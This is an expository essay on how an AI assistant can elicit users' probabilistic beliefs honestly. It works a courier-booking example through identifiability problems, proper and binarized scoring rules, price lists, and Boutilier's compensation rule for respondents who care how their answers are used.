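# Getting honest answers about beliefs from users whose answers will shape an AI's behavior

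## Why an assistant asks what users believe, and why users may not say

Belief elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state a belief as a number. The number is the probability she gives to something being true or happening, such as a medicine working or a parcel arriving late. The subject goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who proposed in work published in the 1930s to infer a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept. Economists now routinely collect these probabilities to make forecasts and to study how people handle information.

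AI assistants answer users' questions and increasingly buy and book things for them, but an assistant can see only what a user chooses, not why. She may care a great deal about some outcome, or she may just think it likely, and the two explanations call for different help. The assistant can ask her what she believes, but if she knows that her answer will change what it does, she has a reason to distort her answer.

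### What a single choice reveals

Take a user with a parcel to send. A courier costs $30 more than ordinary post and, to keep the arithmetic simple, always arrives on time. She pays the $30 because she fears the post will be late. If she weighs a possible loss by multiplying it by its probability, her choice reveals one inequality:

(probability of lateness) × (loss if late) ≥ $30

Her value here is the loss in dollars, meaning how much she cares about the outcome. A belief of 0.1 implies a loss of at least $300, while a belief of 0.6 implies a loss of at least $50. The purchase could equally well come from a user who trusts the post but stands to lose a client, or from one who thinks the post is hopeless but would be only mildly annoyed by a delay. Finding the highest price she would pay does not help much. If it is exactly $60, then her belief multiplied by her loss is $60, but many combinations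 of belief and loss give that product.

The product of how likely she thinks a late delivery is and how much it would cost her is enough to predict whether she will buy the courier again. It is not enough to judge whether she should if the assistant knows something she does not. Suppose delivery records show that 12% of such parcels arrive late. If lateness would cost her $300, avoiding that risk is worth $36 and the courier is a good buy. If it would cost her $50, avoiding the risk is worth only $6, and she is wasting most of what she pays for the courier.

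Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, found the same problem in employment contracts. An employer can ascribe to a worker probabilities and values that fit her choices under the standard theory but are not her own. A contract based on them may then lead her to act against the employer's interest.

### Why watching her longer does not settle it

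Economists know the general problem as state-dependent utility, and Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets it out compactly. Suppose a belief μ and a utility u account for everything a person chooses, where utility measures how good each result is for her and may differ between states of the world (late, on time). Take any other belief μ̃ that gives every state some chance, and rescale her utility in each state s:

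ũ(s) = u(s) × μ(s) / μ̃(s)

The new pair gives every option the same expected utility as the old one, so we can't use the user's choices to distinguish them. Changing the courier user's probability of late post from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies the utilities in the late state by 6 and those in the on-time state by 4/9. A $50 loss from lateness becomes 300. The $30 fee becomes 180 if the post would have been late and about 13.3 if not, which still averages 30 under the new probabilities.

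The usual solution is to assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. A side bet then reveals her belief. If she will pay up to $6 for a ticket that pays $10 when the post is late, she gives lateness a probability of 0.6. The assumption is probably harmless for small sums and an ordinary parcel, but Tsakas gives an example where it matters. A man is paralyzed and may or may not recover within the year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well and can enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies 0.75. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective probability rests on this assumption. In a letter quoted by Tsakas, Savage conceded that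 the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it" for want of a better theory.

Tsakas proposes asking about a proxy, something in which she has no stake once the main outcome is settled. Suppose the husband had a 50% chance of receiving a new drug in a trial. Once he has either recovered or stayed paralyzed, she does not care whether he had the drug, so her bets on the drug in each case reveal probabilities undistorted by her stake in his recovery. With invented numbers, suppose she gives a 0.6 probability that he had the drug if he recovers, and 0.2 if he does not. Only an overall 0.75 probability of recovery is consistent with the 50% chance of receiving the drug, and Bayes' rule then gives 0.6 as her probability that he recovers without it. The method corrects for money being worth more to her in one outcome than another, but a person who can see how the proxy answers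 will be used may still distort them.

All of this assumes that she chooses sensibly given what she believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is the procedure, sound or faulty, that turns her wants into actions. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). Their first theorem is that any behavior fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces that behavior whatever the reward is. So the courier purchase fits a competent person who dislikes delay, but it also fits someone who wants the parcel to be late and always picks the option that thwarts her, or someone who has no preferences and buys courier delivery anyway.

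Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate ones, because these are among the shortest to write down, and reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length. An observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. This is a worst-case result, and people do infer one another's wants every day. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must already share such assumptions. Asking a user what she believes does not avoid the theorem, because her answer is also behavior, and treating it as honest is itself a normative assumption.

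### Supplying the missing belief

Behavior alone rarely reveals both what a person wants and what she believes, so applied economists mostly assume the beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economics and machine learning use to infer wants from behavior. By their formula, even a problem with two states and two actions has 11 numbers describing a person's patience, rewards and beliefs, and her behavior supplies only 2. A common remedy, "rational expectations", is to assume that her beliefs match the true frequencies. For the courier user, this means assuming that she too believes the probability is 0.12 and inferring from her purchase a loss of at least $250, when at her real belief of 0.6 the loss might be $50. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, describes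 this kind of error by saying that a learned reward can "absorb beliefs". Occasionally, researchers can instead assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, where it is safe to assume that the server wants to win the game, so the choice of serves reveals what the server believes about each one.

Other researchers try to model the mistaken belief itself. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) was an early example. In its experiments, people asked to explain someone's odd route to a meal often suggested, unprompted, a false belief, such as not knowing that a restaurant was closed. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show what goes wrong when a system ignores such beliefs. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly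 and wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot out on the right, so she prefers the path that goes left. A system that assumes she knows the layout would infer that she likes the left edge. Their alternative scores each path by the reward collected along it plus her own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward that will follow. Under two axioms about the consistency of her preferences, this method recovers her goal.

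*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers how an AI system can learn from a person's ratings of its work. In an earlier experiment, evaluators praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the system knows they believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can infer that their praise was for grasping. The paper models a rating as a sum over features of the scene, where each feature's value to the evaluator is multiplied by the degree to which she believes it is present. The system then solves for the values. Some ambiguity may remain, because if she never believes a feature is present, her ratings don't show how much she would like it. The ambiguity disappears when her beliefs across all the scenes she sees vary enough to span the combinations of features that really occur. But the basic theory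 assumes her beliefs are known, whereas the courier user's belief is the unknown number.

The assistant also can't simply wait for her to learn the truth about the post. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what suits her. If the observer can assume only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks toward zero, it can learn which option is best for her, but no method is guaranteed to recover how strongly she prefers it, or how much she would lose with another option. The assistant therefore asks her what she believes.

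### How an honest answer loses her the courier

The assistant puts lateness at 0.12. The user reports a probability r. Her past purchase implies that r times her loss is at least $30, and the assistant takes the smallest loss consistent with that, 30/r. It then applies its own probability and keeps the courier only if

0.12 × 30/r ≥ 30, that is, if r ≤ 0.12.

This is its decision rule, the mapping from her answer to what it does next.

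| She reports | Loss the assistant infers | Worth of avoiding lateness at 0.12 | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $600 | $72 | stays |
| 0.10 | $300 | $36 | stays |
| 0.12 | $250 | $30 | stays, just |
| 0.30 | $100 | $12 | goes |
| 0.60 | $50 | $6 | goes |

She believes the probability is 0.6. If she reports that, she loses the courier she wants, but she can keep it by falsely reporting 0.1. The assistant in this example earns no commission and serves only her, so the conflict comes entirely from its replacing her belief with its own. If it had used her number throughout, the expected loss would have been r × 30/r, or $30 whatever she reported, and she would always have kept the courier. She would then have had no reason to misreport her belief, and the assistant would have had no reason to ask for it.

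Whether shading her answer helps her depends on how much lateness would cost her. Suppose it would cost $100. She believes the $30 courier would save her $60 on average, but based on the delivery records it would save only $12. If the records are right, her misreport costs her $18 on average. Now suppose lateness would cost her $300. The courier is then worth $36 even at the assistant's odds, but she still wouldn't get it by answering honestly, because the assistant assumed the smallest loss that fits. In that case, the false answer makes up for a fault in the assistant's rule. The assistant could also ask how much lateness would cost her, but she could shade that answer too.

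Oddly, to keep the courier she must claim to be *less* worried about the post than she is. A user who thought the assistant would act on her own probability might exaggerate it instead. If she reported 0.9, the assistant would infer a loss of $33 and not use the courier. The assistant therefore cannot correct for shading with a fixed discount, because the direction of the error depends on how the user thinks the rule works.

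Some published tests expect an AI to replace a user's mistaken belief with an accurate one when it acts. In *BASIS* (2026), a test of AI agents, a user sees only an error message about a missing software module, but the real problem is that she is working in the wrong environment, and a good agent switches to the right one. *MindHelper* (2026) requires a robot to stay silent about a person's false belief until it blocks the task, and then to fetch the apple from where it really is. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) instead tests whether an assistant corrects misinformation in what the user writes. When correction works, it removes the conflict, because a user who comes to accept 0.12 has nothing left to protect. But she may have grounds of her own, such as two parcels that her local office lost last month, and then she and the assistant still disagree. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of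 Human Values* (2025) leaves open whether an AI should serve what a person wants or what she would want with accurate beliefs, and gives the example of someone who smokes only because she thinks it is harmless.

A shared goal does not rule all this out. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses "assistance games", in which the user and assistant share a reward function that the assistant is initially unsure of. That design removes the assistant's incentive to deceive, but the user's side is less simple. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's belief about the human may shape what the robot does, which makes that belief "strategically relevant to the human". This is usually good, since she can act in ways that teach the robot. The courier user is also teaching, in a way, but she conveys a false loss to get the delivery she sincerely thinks is right.

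### Conflicts that need no disagreement about the facts

The user may have an outside stake in her answer, meaning she gains or loses depending on how it is used, even when she and the assistant agree on every probability.

The assistant may also serve a company or third parties. If a user's employer pays for delivery and its assistant approves couriers only when she puts the probability of lateness above 0.5, she has a reason to say 0.6 whatever she believes. Fixed safety rules can also give users a reason to misreport. An assistant might refuse to book air freight whenever the sender gives more than a 5% chance that a secondhand device still has its lithium battery inside, so a sender in a hurry has a reason to say 4% even if she thinks the chance is higher. The assistant cannot waive this rule in exchange for an honest answer, because the rule protects other people. An assistant may also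 pool many users' answers into one estimate, and a user who wants that estimate to be higher can raise it by overstating her own.

### Where an answer goes

Her answer can take effect in this reply, in stored memory or in later training.

In the courier example, it changes the current reply. She sees the result at once and could work out the threshold after a few tries.

If the assistant stores her answer, it can also affect decisions she has not thought of yet. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes an assistant whose memory holds claims about the user, drawn from her statements, choices and corrections, each marked as active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at her request. Suppose her false 0.1 leaves behind the claim that a late parcel costs her $300. Months later the assistant meets a $25 upgrade that would prevent a 12% risk of delay, values it at $36 (12% of $300), and buys it.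 She can retract the claim, but retraction only restricts its use, and the scheme has no mark for a claim that was untrue when she made it.

When answers are used for training, their effect is remote and spread over everyone who uses the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this case. Dandekar and colleagues told participants that their preferences would help to improve a self-driving car, then asked them to choose between clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Before choosing, one group of 46 watched the car drive well, a second group of 46 watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group of 46 watched neither. People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only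 answers in which people reported extremely high confidence, and neither group differed reliably from the third. People's preferences therefore seem to depend on what they think the system being trained can do. Since every group was told that its answers were for training, the experiment cannot show whether knowing this changed their answers.

### Misreports that nobody intends

A misreport is any stated belief that differs from the belief the person holds, whatever the reason, and many have nothing to do with steering. The courier user may hold 0.6 and say 0.3 because she has never put a number on a worry before and picks one that sounds moderate. She may say 0.3 because she does not like to think of herself as anxious, or because the assistant has just remarked that the post is quite reliable and contradicting it feels rude. (If she holds 0.6, says 0.6 and the true rate is 0.12, her belief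 is wrong but her report is accurate.)

Different causes call for different remedies. Payments for accuracy, which economists call scoring rules, are meant for people who could give an honest number but need a reason to. They may do little for someone who cannot work out the number, and a clearer question might help more. A polite user might answer better if the assistant asked before giving its own view. To the assistant, though, a 0.3 looks the same whether it comes from tact, vanity or calculation, and it implies the same $100 loss.

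## Payment rules that make an honest probability the best answer

A simple scheme that pays for accuracy can reward a false answer. The theory is easiest to follow for a person with no outside stake, so suppose the assistant asks the courier user whether a stranger's parcel, sent by ordinary post from her local office, will be late. She believes the probability is 0.6. She does not care whether it is late, the assistant will do nothing with her answer, and both of them will find out when the parcel arrived.

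A scoring rule sets two payments for every report r she might give, one if the parcel is late and another if it is on time. The rule is proper if her honest report always has the highest expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

A "linear" rule, which pays her $10 times the probability she gave to whatever happened, is not proper. If she honestly reports 0.6, she gets $6 if the parcel is late and $4 if it is on time, which averages $5.20 at her own odds. If she reports 1, she gets $10 or nothing, which averages $6. For anyone whose belief is above 0.5, the expected payment rises in a straight line with the report, so they do best by claiming certainty.

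### The quadratic scoring rule

The remedy that economists use most came from weather forecasting. As Schotter and Trevino (2013) recount in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, Glenn Brier derived the quadratic scoring rule in 1950 to give forecasters a reason to state their honest opinion about the chance of rain. It starts from a full payment and subtracts the square of the error, counting the outcome as 1 if the parcel is late and 0 if it is not. With a full payment of $10:

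pay if late = $10 × [1 − (1 − r)²]

pay if on time = $10 × [1 − r²]

| She reports | Pay if late | Pay if on time | Average at her belief of 0.6 | Cost of the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.90 | $9.90 | $5.10 | $2.50 |
| 0.3 | $5.10 | $9.10 | $6.70 | $0.90 |
| 0.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $0.10 |
| 0.6 | $8.40 | $6.40 | $7.60 | none |
| 0.8 | $9.60 | $3.60 | $7.20 | $0.40 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $0 | $6.00 | $1.60 |

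To see that honesty always wins, write p for her belief and leave out the $10. Her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term contains her report. It is zero when r = p and lowers her payment otherwise, so the honest report is the best one. Reporting r while believing p costs her, on average, (r − p)² times the size of the payment.

The cost of a lie grows with the square of the error, so small lies cost very little. If a user believes the probability is 0.6, saying 0.1 costs them $2.50, but saying 0.55 costs only 2.5 cents. The full payment would have to be $400 for the second lie to cost a dollar.

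### Why every proper rule is a convex curve

*ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides (Healy, 2026), explains the general theory with a graph. A person's belief that the parcel will be late runs along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and her expected payment runs up the side. A bet that pays $100 if the parcel is late is a straight line rising from $0 at the left edge to $100 at the right. The opposite bet is a line falling from $100 to $0. The lines cross at 0.5, so her choice between the bets shows only which side of 0.5 her belief is on. A third option, a certain $75, is a flat line. It lies above both bets when her belief is between 0.25 and 0.75, so her choice now places her belief in one of three ranges. More bets divide the scale more finely, and in the limit there is a bet for every belief.

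A scoring rule is a menu of this kind, with one bet for each report. Each bet's line starts at the on-time payment on the left edge and ends at the late payment on the right. She picks the line that is highest at her own belief. Plotting the highest line's height at each belief gives a convex curve, meaning one that bends upward like a bowl, because the top of a set of straight lines cannot bend downward. Honesty is best for her if the line for a report of 0.6 is tangent to the curve at 0.6. Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that every proper rule gives a convex curve and its tangents, and that the ends of any convex curve's tangents give the payments of a proper rule. If the curve has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper.

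For the $10 quadratic rule, the curve is a shallow bowl, $10 high at both edges and $7.50 in the middle. The tangent at 0.6 runs from $6.40 to $8.40. The line for a report of 0.1 runs from $9.90 to $1.90. At a belief of 0.6 that line is at $5.10, which is $2.50 below the curve, so the misreport costs $2.50 in expected payment. The linear rule's curve is a V whose two arms are the lines for reports of 0 and 1. Every other report's line touches the curve only at the point of the V, so a report between 0 and 1 is a best answer only when the belief is 0.5.

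Any convex curve gives a proper rule, so there are infinitely many. The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is appealing when there are many possible outcomes, because her score doesn't depend on how she divided the remaining probability among the others. But if she gave a probability of 0 to something that then happens, she would owe an infinite amount, and capping the loss makes the rule no longer strictly proper.

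The quadratic rule has a few technical advantages. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of elicitation methods, proves that if payments must stay within a given range, any other proper rule gives weaker incentives for honesty than the quadratic rule near at least one belief. Healy adds that if people can answer only in round numbers, such as tenths, only the quadratic rule and its rescaled versions always make the nearest round number the best answer.

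Savage's theorem also implies that switching to a different smooth proper rule cannot remove one temptation to misreport. Suppose someone thinks the parcel has only a 0.05 chance of being late. If she reports 0.25 instead, she loses 60 cents if it is on time ($9.38 instead of $9.98) and gains $3.40 if it is late ($4.38 instead of $0.98). Honesty still earns her 40 cents more on average, because she thinks lateness is so unlikely, but the trade can look tempting. Under any smooth proper rule, a person with a belief of 0.05 who shifts her report slightly toward the middle gains 19 times as much in the unlikely case as she loses in the likely one. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people give in to this temptation.

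### What risk aversion does

All this assumes that she cares only about her average payment, which economists call being risk neutral. According to Schlag and colleagues, most people in laboratory studies are risk averse even over small sums, meaning they will accept a lower average payment to avoid a bad result.

Suppose that her satisfaction from a payment is its square root, so that $9 is only three times as good as $1. Schotter and Trevino give a formula for the best report under the quadratic rule, due to Theo Offerman and three colleagues. Leaving out any distortion in how she weighs probabilities, it is

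r = p / [p + (1 − p) × k]

where k is how much an extra dollar is worth to her if the parcel is on time, divided by how much it is worth if the parcel is late. For a risk-neutral person k is 1 and the best report is p. With square-root utility and a belief of 0.8, k comes to about 1.43, because the on-time payment is the smaller one and an extra dollar there is worth more. Her best report is then about 0.74. Compared with honesty, this costs her 4 cents on average but raises the worse of her two payments from $3.60 to $4.52. At the courier user's belief of 0.6, the same taste for safety gives a report of about 0.58.

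Risk aversion pulls reports toward 0.5. At 0.5 the two payments are equal, so an extremely cautious person can say 0.5 and collect a guaranteed $7.50 whatever she thinks about the post. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, treats this as the main problem with the quadratic rule.

Frank Ramsey suggested keeping the sums small, because he thought people are nearly risk neutral about pennies. But with square-root utility, the payment size cancels out of the formula, so the best report stays at 0.74 whether the full payment is $10 or 10 cents. Schlag and colleagues cite a proof by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich that smaller payments reduce the bias only for people whose aversion to risk, measured in proportion to the sum involved, grows with the sum. People did behave that way in Armantier and Treich's experiment. However, smaller payments also give people less reason to think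 about the question.

If the assistant knew exactly how the user valued money, it could adjust the payments to cancel the bias. It would pay the square-root user the square of the quadratic score, and her square-root valuation would undo the squaring. Without that knowledge, it can't rely on fixed sums, because Karl Schlag and Joël van der Weele proved in 2013 that no rule paying a set amount for each outcome makes honesty best for people of every risk attitude. Schotter and Trevino explain that the designer faces two unknowns, the user's belief and her attitude to money, but has only one outcome on which to base the payment.

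### Paying in chances instead of dollars

Cedric Smith proposed a way around this in 1961, though he and Savage each credited the other with the idea. The designer fixes a single prize and uses the user's score to set her chance of winning it. She either wins the prize or gets nothing, so it doesn't matter how she would value the sums in between. She wants the best chance of the prize whether she is cautious or reckless.

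Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, developed the version that experimenters now use. She reports r, her probability that the parcel will be late. Once the outcome is known, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins the prize if her squared error is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the parcel is late and 1 − r² if it is on time. These chances match the payments in the table above, with each dollar converted to ten percentage points. If she honestly reports 0.6, she has an 84% chance of winning if the parcel is late and 64% if it is on time, or 76% overall. If she falsely reports 0.1, her overall chance is 51%.

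She doesn't have to be risk neutral, and Hossain and Okui show that the rule can work even for people who don't follow expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. But the 76% combines two kinds of chance. The 84% and 64% are objective because a computer produces them, while the 0.6 is her opinion about the post. Healy calls the assumption that she will combine them "subjective-objective reduction", meaning that she treats the whole arrangement as exactly as good as a plain 76% lottery. Healy also shows that this assumption is necessary for honesty to be best for her under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule.

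Suppose someone instead judges each report by the lower of the two chances of winning it could give her, because she distrusts her own opinion about the post. She will report 0.5, which gives her a 75% chance of winning either way, even though she thinks the post will probably be late. Smith's method removes the pull toward 0.5 that comes from her attitude to money, but not the pull that comes from her attitude to unknown odds.

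### The price list

Another way to use a single prize is to ask her for a series of simple choices. The idea goes back to Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who in 1964 described a way to get people to reveal the price at which they would trade something. In their method, the person names her price for an item, chance sets the actual price, and she trades only if the actual price is at least as good for her as the one she named. She can't influence the actual price, so she gains nothing by naming a false one. If the item is a ticket that pays $10 if the parcel is late, the price she names still depends on her attitude to risk, because she is comparing a gamble with certain money. Several researchers independently found that asking for a probability instead of a price solves that problem.

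Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents the result as a list of 100 questions. For a $10 prize, it would look like this:

| Row | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 if the parcel is late | 1% chance of $10 |
| 2 | $10 if the parcel is late | 2% chance of $10 |
| … | … | … |
| 60 | $10 if the parcel is late | 60% chance of $10 |
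| … | … | … |
| 100 | $10 if the parcel is late | 100% chance of $10 |

She chooses the bet on the parcel in the early rows and at some point switches to the lottery. The switching point is her stated belief. The experimenter draws one row at random and gives her whatever she chose in it. In practice, she names the switching point and the experimenter fills in the rows.

If she believes 0.6 but switches at 0.1, nothing changes in rows 1 to 10 or above row 60. In rows 11 to 60, she gets a lottery with a chance of 11%, 12% and so on up to 60%, instead of a bet that she rates at 60%. The lie leaves her worse off in 49 rows and better off in none. To conclude that she will be honest, Healy needs to assume only that she prefers an arrangement that is at least as good in every row and better in some (statewise dominance). Healy doesn't have to assume that she combines her 0.6 with the chances of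 drawing each row.

Anyone who satisfies subjective-objective reduction also satisfies statewise dominance, but the reverse does not hold. So honesty is the best answer to the price list for everyone the binarized rule suits, and for some other people too. For someone who combines all the chances, the list is equivalent to a scoring rule with the convex curve ½(1 + p²), and reporting r when she believes p lowers her chance of winning the prize by (r − p)²/2. Saying 0.1 instead of 0.6 lowers it by 12.5 percentage points, half as much as under the binarized rule. The list therefore gives weaker incentives, but it has the advantage that the random draw breaks one complicated gamble into rows that she can consider separately.

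The switching point is a probability only if she also treats the bet on the parcel like a lottery with a definite chance of winning. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might switch at 0.5 when the prize depends on the parcel being late and at 0.3 when it depends on the parcel being on time. Her choices would be sincere, but the two numbers add up to 0.8 rather than 1, so they cannot both be probabilities. Healy thinks such a switching point is still a useful measure of how likely the event seems to her.

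Such a person may also consider the whole list at once, working out her overall chance of the prize if the parcel is late and if it is on time. Answering each row honestly may then no longer suit her best. In a later talk, *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, Healy doubts that this matters much. In an experiment he ran with Samantha Stelnicki, only about 2% of people made choices that fit such a strategy. He is more concerned about layout, because he and Brown found that putting all the rows on one screen can change what people choose in a given row.

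Edi Karni's 2009 version replaces the list with a rising clock. The chance of winning the lottery climbs from 0 to 1, and the user stays with the bet on the parcel until the lottery looks as good. Charles Holt and Angela Smith tried the list itself in 2016, asking people which of two urns a series of colored balls had come from. All these versions share the same theory and differ only in how easy they are to understand.

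### Correcting the answer afterwards

A researcher can also keep the quadratic rule and correct the biased answers later. Offerman and colleagues did this in 2009 by first using the rule to ask people about rolls of two ten-sided dice, for which everyone could know the true chance. The answers show how each person's reports differ from the true chances. If someone says 0.74 about a roll with a known chance of 0.8, the researcher reads her later answer of 0.74 about the post as 0.8.

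The correction doesn't require knowing why she shades her answers, and it works for distorted weighing of probabilities as well as risk aversion. But it assumes that she shades her reports of known chances and of her own opinions in the same way. It also works only if each belief leads to a different report, and Offerman and colleagues found that many people reported 0.5 for a whole range of middling chances. When such a person reports 0.5 about the post, the researcher cannot tell which belief in that range she holds.

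The clustering plausibly occurs because the two payments are equal at 0.5, which gives a person who dwells on the worse result a reason to stay there. The late payment is the smaller of the two below 0.5 and the larger above it. Amit Kothiyal and colleagues proposed a rule that keeps the same payment larger whatever she reports. For example, adding $10 to every late payment would do this, and the rule would still be proper because a fixed bonus for lateness does not depend on her report. Offerman and Asa Palley instead gave less weight to payments that people see as losses. In their experiment, people then reported known chances correctly without any correction.

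Steffen Andersen and colleagues use statistics for the same purpose. They give people a range of bets and estimate their beliefs and attitudes to risk together, but they must assume a particular mathematical form for how people value money. Both approaches take many questions per person. Schlag and colleagues judge Offerman's correction worth the trouble only when the researcher wants to measure many beliefs in the same people. It might therefore suit an assistant that talks to the same user for months, but not one that has a single question about a parcel.

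### What specialists recommend

*Belief Elicitation* (Healy and Leo, 2024), a handbook chapter dated December 2025, reviews the methods and gives guidance on using them. Healy's web page, *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, turns this guidance into practical instructions and refers readers to the chapter for details. It warns that some of the instructions are "backed by science. Others, not so much." To get the probability of an event, the page recommends a price list with a single switching point. The person should type a number instead of clicking through the rows. The researcher can explain the list in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up and leave it off the answer screen.

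The toolbox also recommends asking "What is the chance that a randomly chosen parcel from this office is late?" rather than "What share of parcels from this office is late?" A person may think many different shares are possible, and it would be unclear which one she was reporting. If the answer is a number, such as how many days the parcel will take, the toolbox advises against asking for an average, which has to be calculated and needs extra assumptions. Asking for her best guess and paying a fixed prize if it is right is simpler, and gives the value she thinks most likely, whatever her attitude to risk. To get her full range of beliefs, the researcher can divide the days into groups, ask for the probability of each group, and pay for one of these answers, chosen at random.

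Holt also recommends the list of choices as the main method, and calls both binarization and after-the-fact corrections "band-aid fixes" for the quadratic rule. Healy and Holt have both worked on the list, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two outsiders would be. Healy summarized the experiments in the talk by saying that the binarized rule and the list "both work fine". The main argument for the list is therefore that it requires weaker assumptions.

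### Two conditions that every rule shares

All of these payments require someone to observe the outcome later and be able to prove it to the person. Healy does not know of any strictly incentive compatible method for events that nobody can check, and suspects that none exists. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 proposed methods that pay people by comparing their answers with other people's. The outcome can be checked for the stranger's parcel, but it may not be for the user's own. If the assistant sends the user's parcel by courier, nobody will learn whether the post would have been late.

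Sometimes researchers can ask about a related event they can observe instead of a hidden one. Healy's talk describes work with Yaron Azrieli, Christopher Chambers and Nicolas Lambert on beliefs about how well a vaccine works. Ann is sure that it protects people half the time. Bob thinks it either always works or never does, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. Asked about one patient, both give a 50% chance that the patient stays healthy. Asked about two patients, Ann gives a 25% chance that both stay healthy and Bob gives 50%. By asking about more patients, the researchers can recover finer details of each person's beliefs, provided they know how the hidden fact produces the results they observe.

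The person must also have no stake in the event or in what anyone does with her answer. Schotter and Trevino note that Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit for the binarized rule, and that other methods share it. Suppose the parcel is now the courier user's own and, like the wife of the paralyzed man, she values money more in one outcome than in the other. If the parcel is late, $10 is worth twice as much to her. On the price list, she would prefer the bet on lateness until the lottery offered a 75% chance of winning. The assistant would record 0.75 even though she believes the probability is 0.6 and chose sincerely in every row.

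A user's stake in how the assistant uses her answer can be much larger than the payment. If lateness would cost her $100, the courier user expects a net gain of $30 from keeping the courier. Even if someone could later establish whether the post would have been late, reporting the false 0.1 that keeps the courier would cost her an average of only $2.50 under the $10 quadratic rule.

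## What changes when the listener will act on the answer

Scoring rules suit people who care only about the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) models an expert who also cares which action a decision maker takes. The expert reports a probability, and the decision maker takes whichever action is best at that probability. In an example from Boutilier's 2011 working paper of the same title, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will rent the hall if it is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the hall is rented, which is a reason to report a high chance of rain.

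The courier user is in a similar position, since the assistant keeps the courier only if she reports 0.12 or less. To see how Boutilier's solution works, suppose for now that the assistant knows a late parcel would cost her $80. Suppose also that the post office publishes its delays, so everyone learns whether the post was late even if her parcel went by courier.

### Paying for accuracy and charging for influence

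Under Boutilier's "compensation rule", the assistant pays her according to a proper scoring rule, then subtracts whatever she gained from the action it took. Compared with ordinary post, the courier leaves her $50 better off if the post would have been late, because she spends $30 to avoid an $80 loss, and $30 worse off if it would have been on time. So when the assistant books the courier, it subtracts $50 from her payment in the first case and adds $30 in the second. She believes the post has a 0.6 chance of being late, so she expects an average deduction of $18, which equals the net benefit she expects from the courier.

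With the $10 quadratic rule, her averages are:

| She reports | Delivery | Score | Worth of the delivery to her | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | post | $7.60 | $0 | $0 | $7.60 |
| 0.12 | courier | $5.30 | $18 | $18 | $5.30 |

The courier's worth and the charge cancel, so only the score is left, and honesty gives her the highest score.

Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty best for her has this form:

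C(p, i) = G(p) − G\*(p)·p + G\*ᵢ(p) − b(i, π(p))

Here p is the set of probabilities she reports, one for each possible outcome, and i is the outcome that occurs. G is a convex curve like those in the previous section, and G\* is its slope. The first three terms are therefore an ordinary proper score. In the last term, π(p) is the action the decision maker takes after her report, and b is what that action is worth to her if i occurs. The formula follows because she ends up with the payment plus b, so this total must be a proper score, and Savage's theorem describes all proper scores. If the curve has no straight stretches, reporting honestly is strictly best.

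She may still prefer not to answer. Boutilier's weaker participation condition requires that an honest expert never expects to pay the decision maker for answering. The stronger condition requires that answering leaves her at least as well off as her favorite action would, whatever she thinks the decision maker would do without her report. The rule in the table fails the stronger condition because, if she thinks the assistant will keep booking the courier when she ignores the question, silence is worth $18 to her and an honest answer only $7.60.

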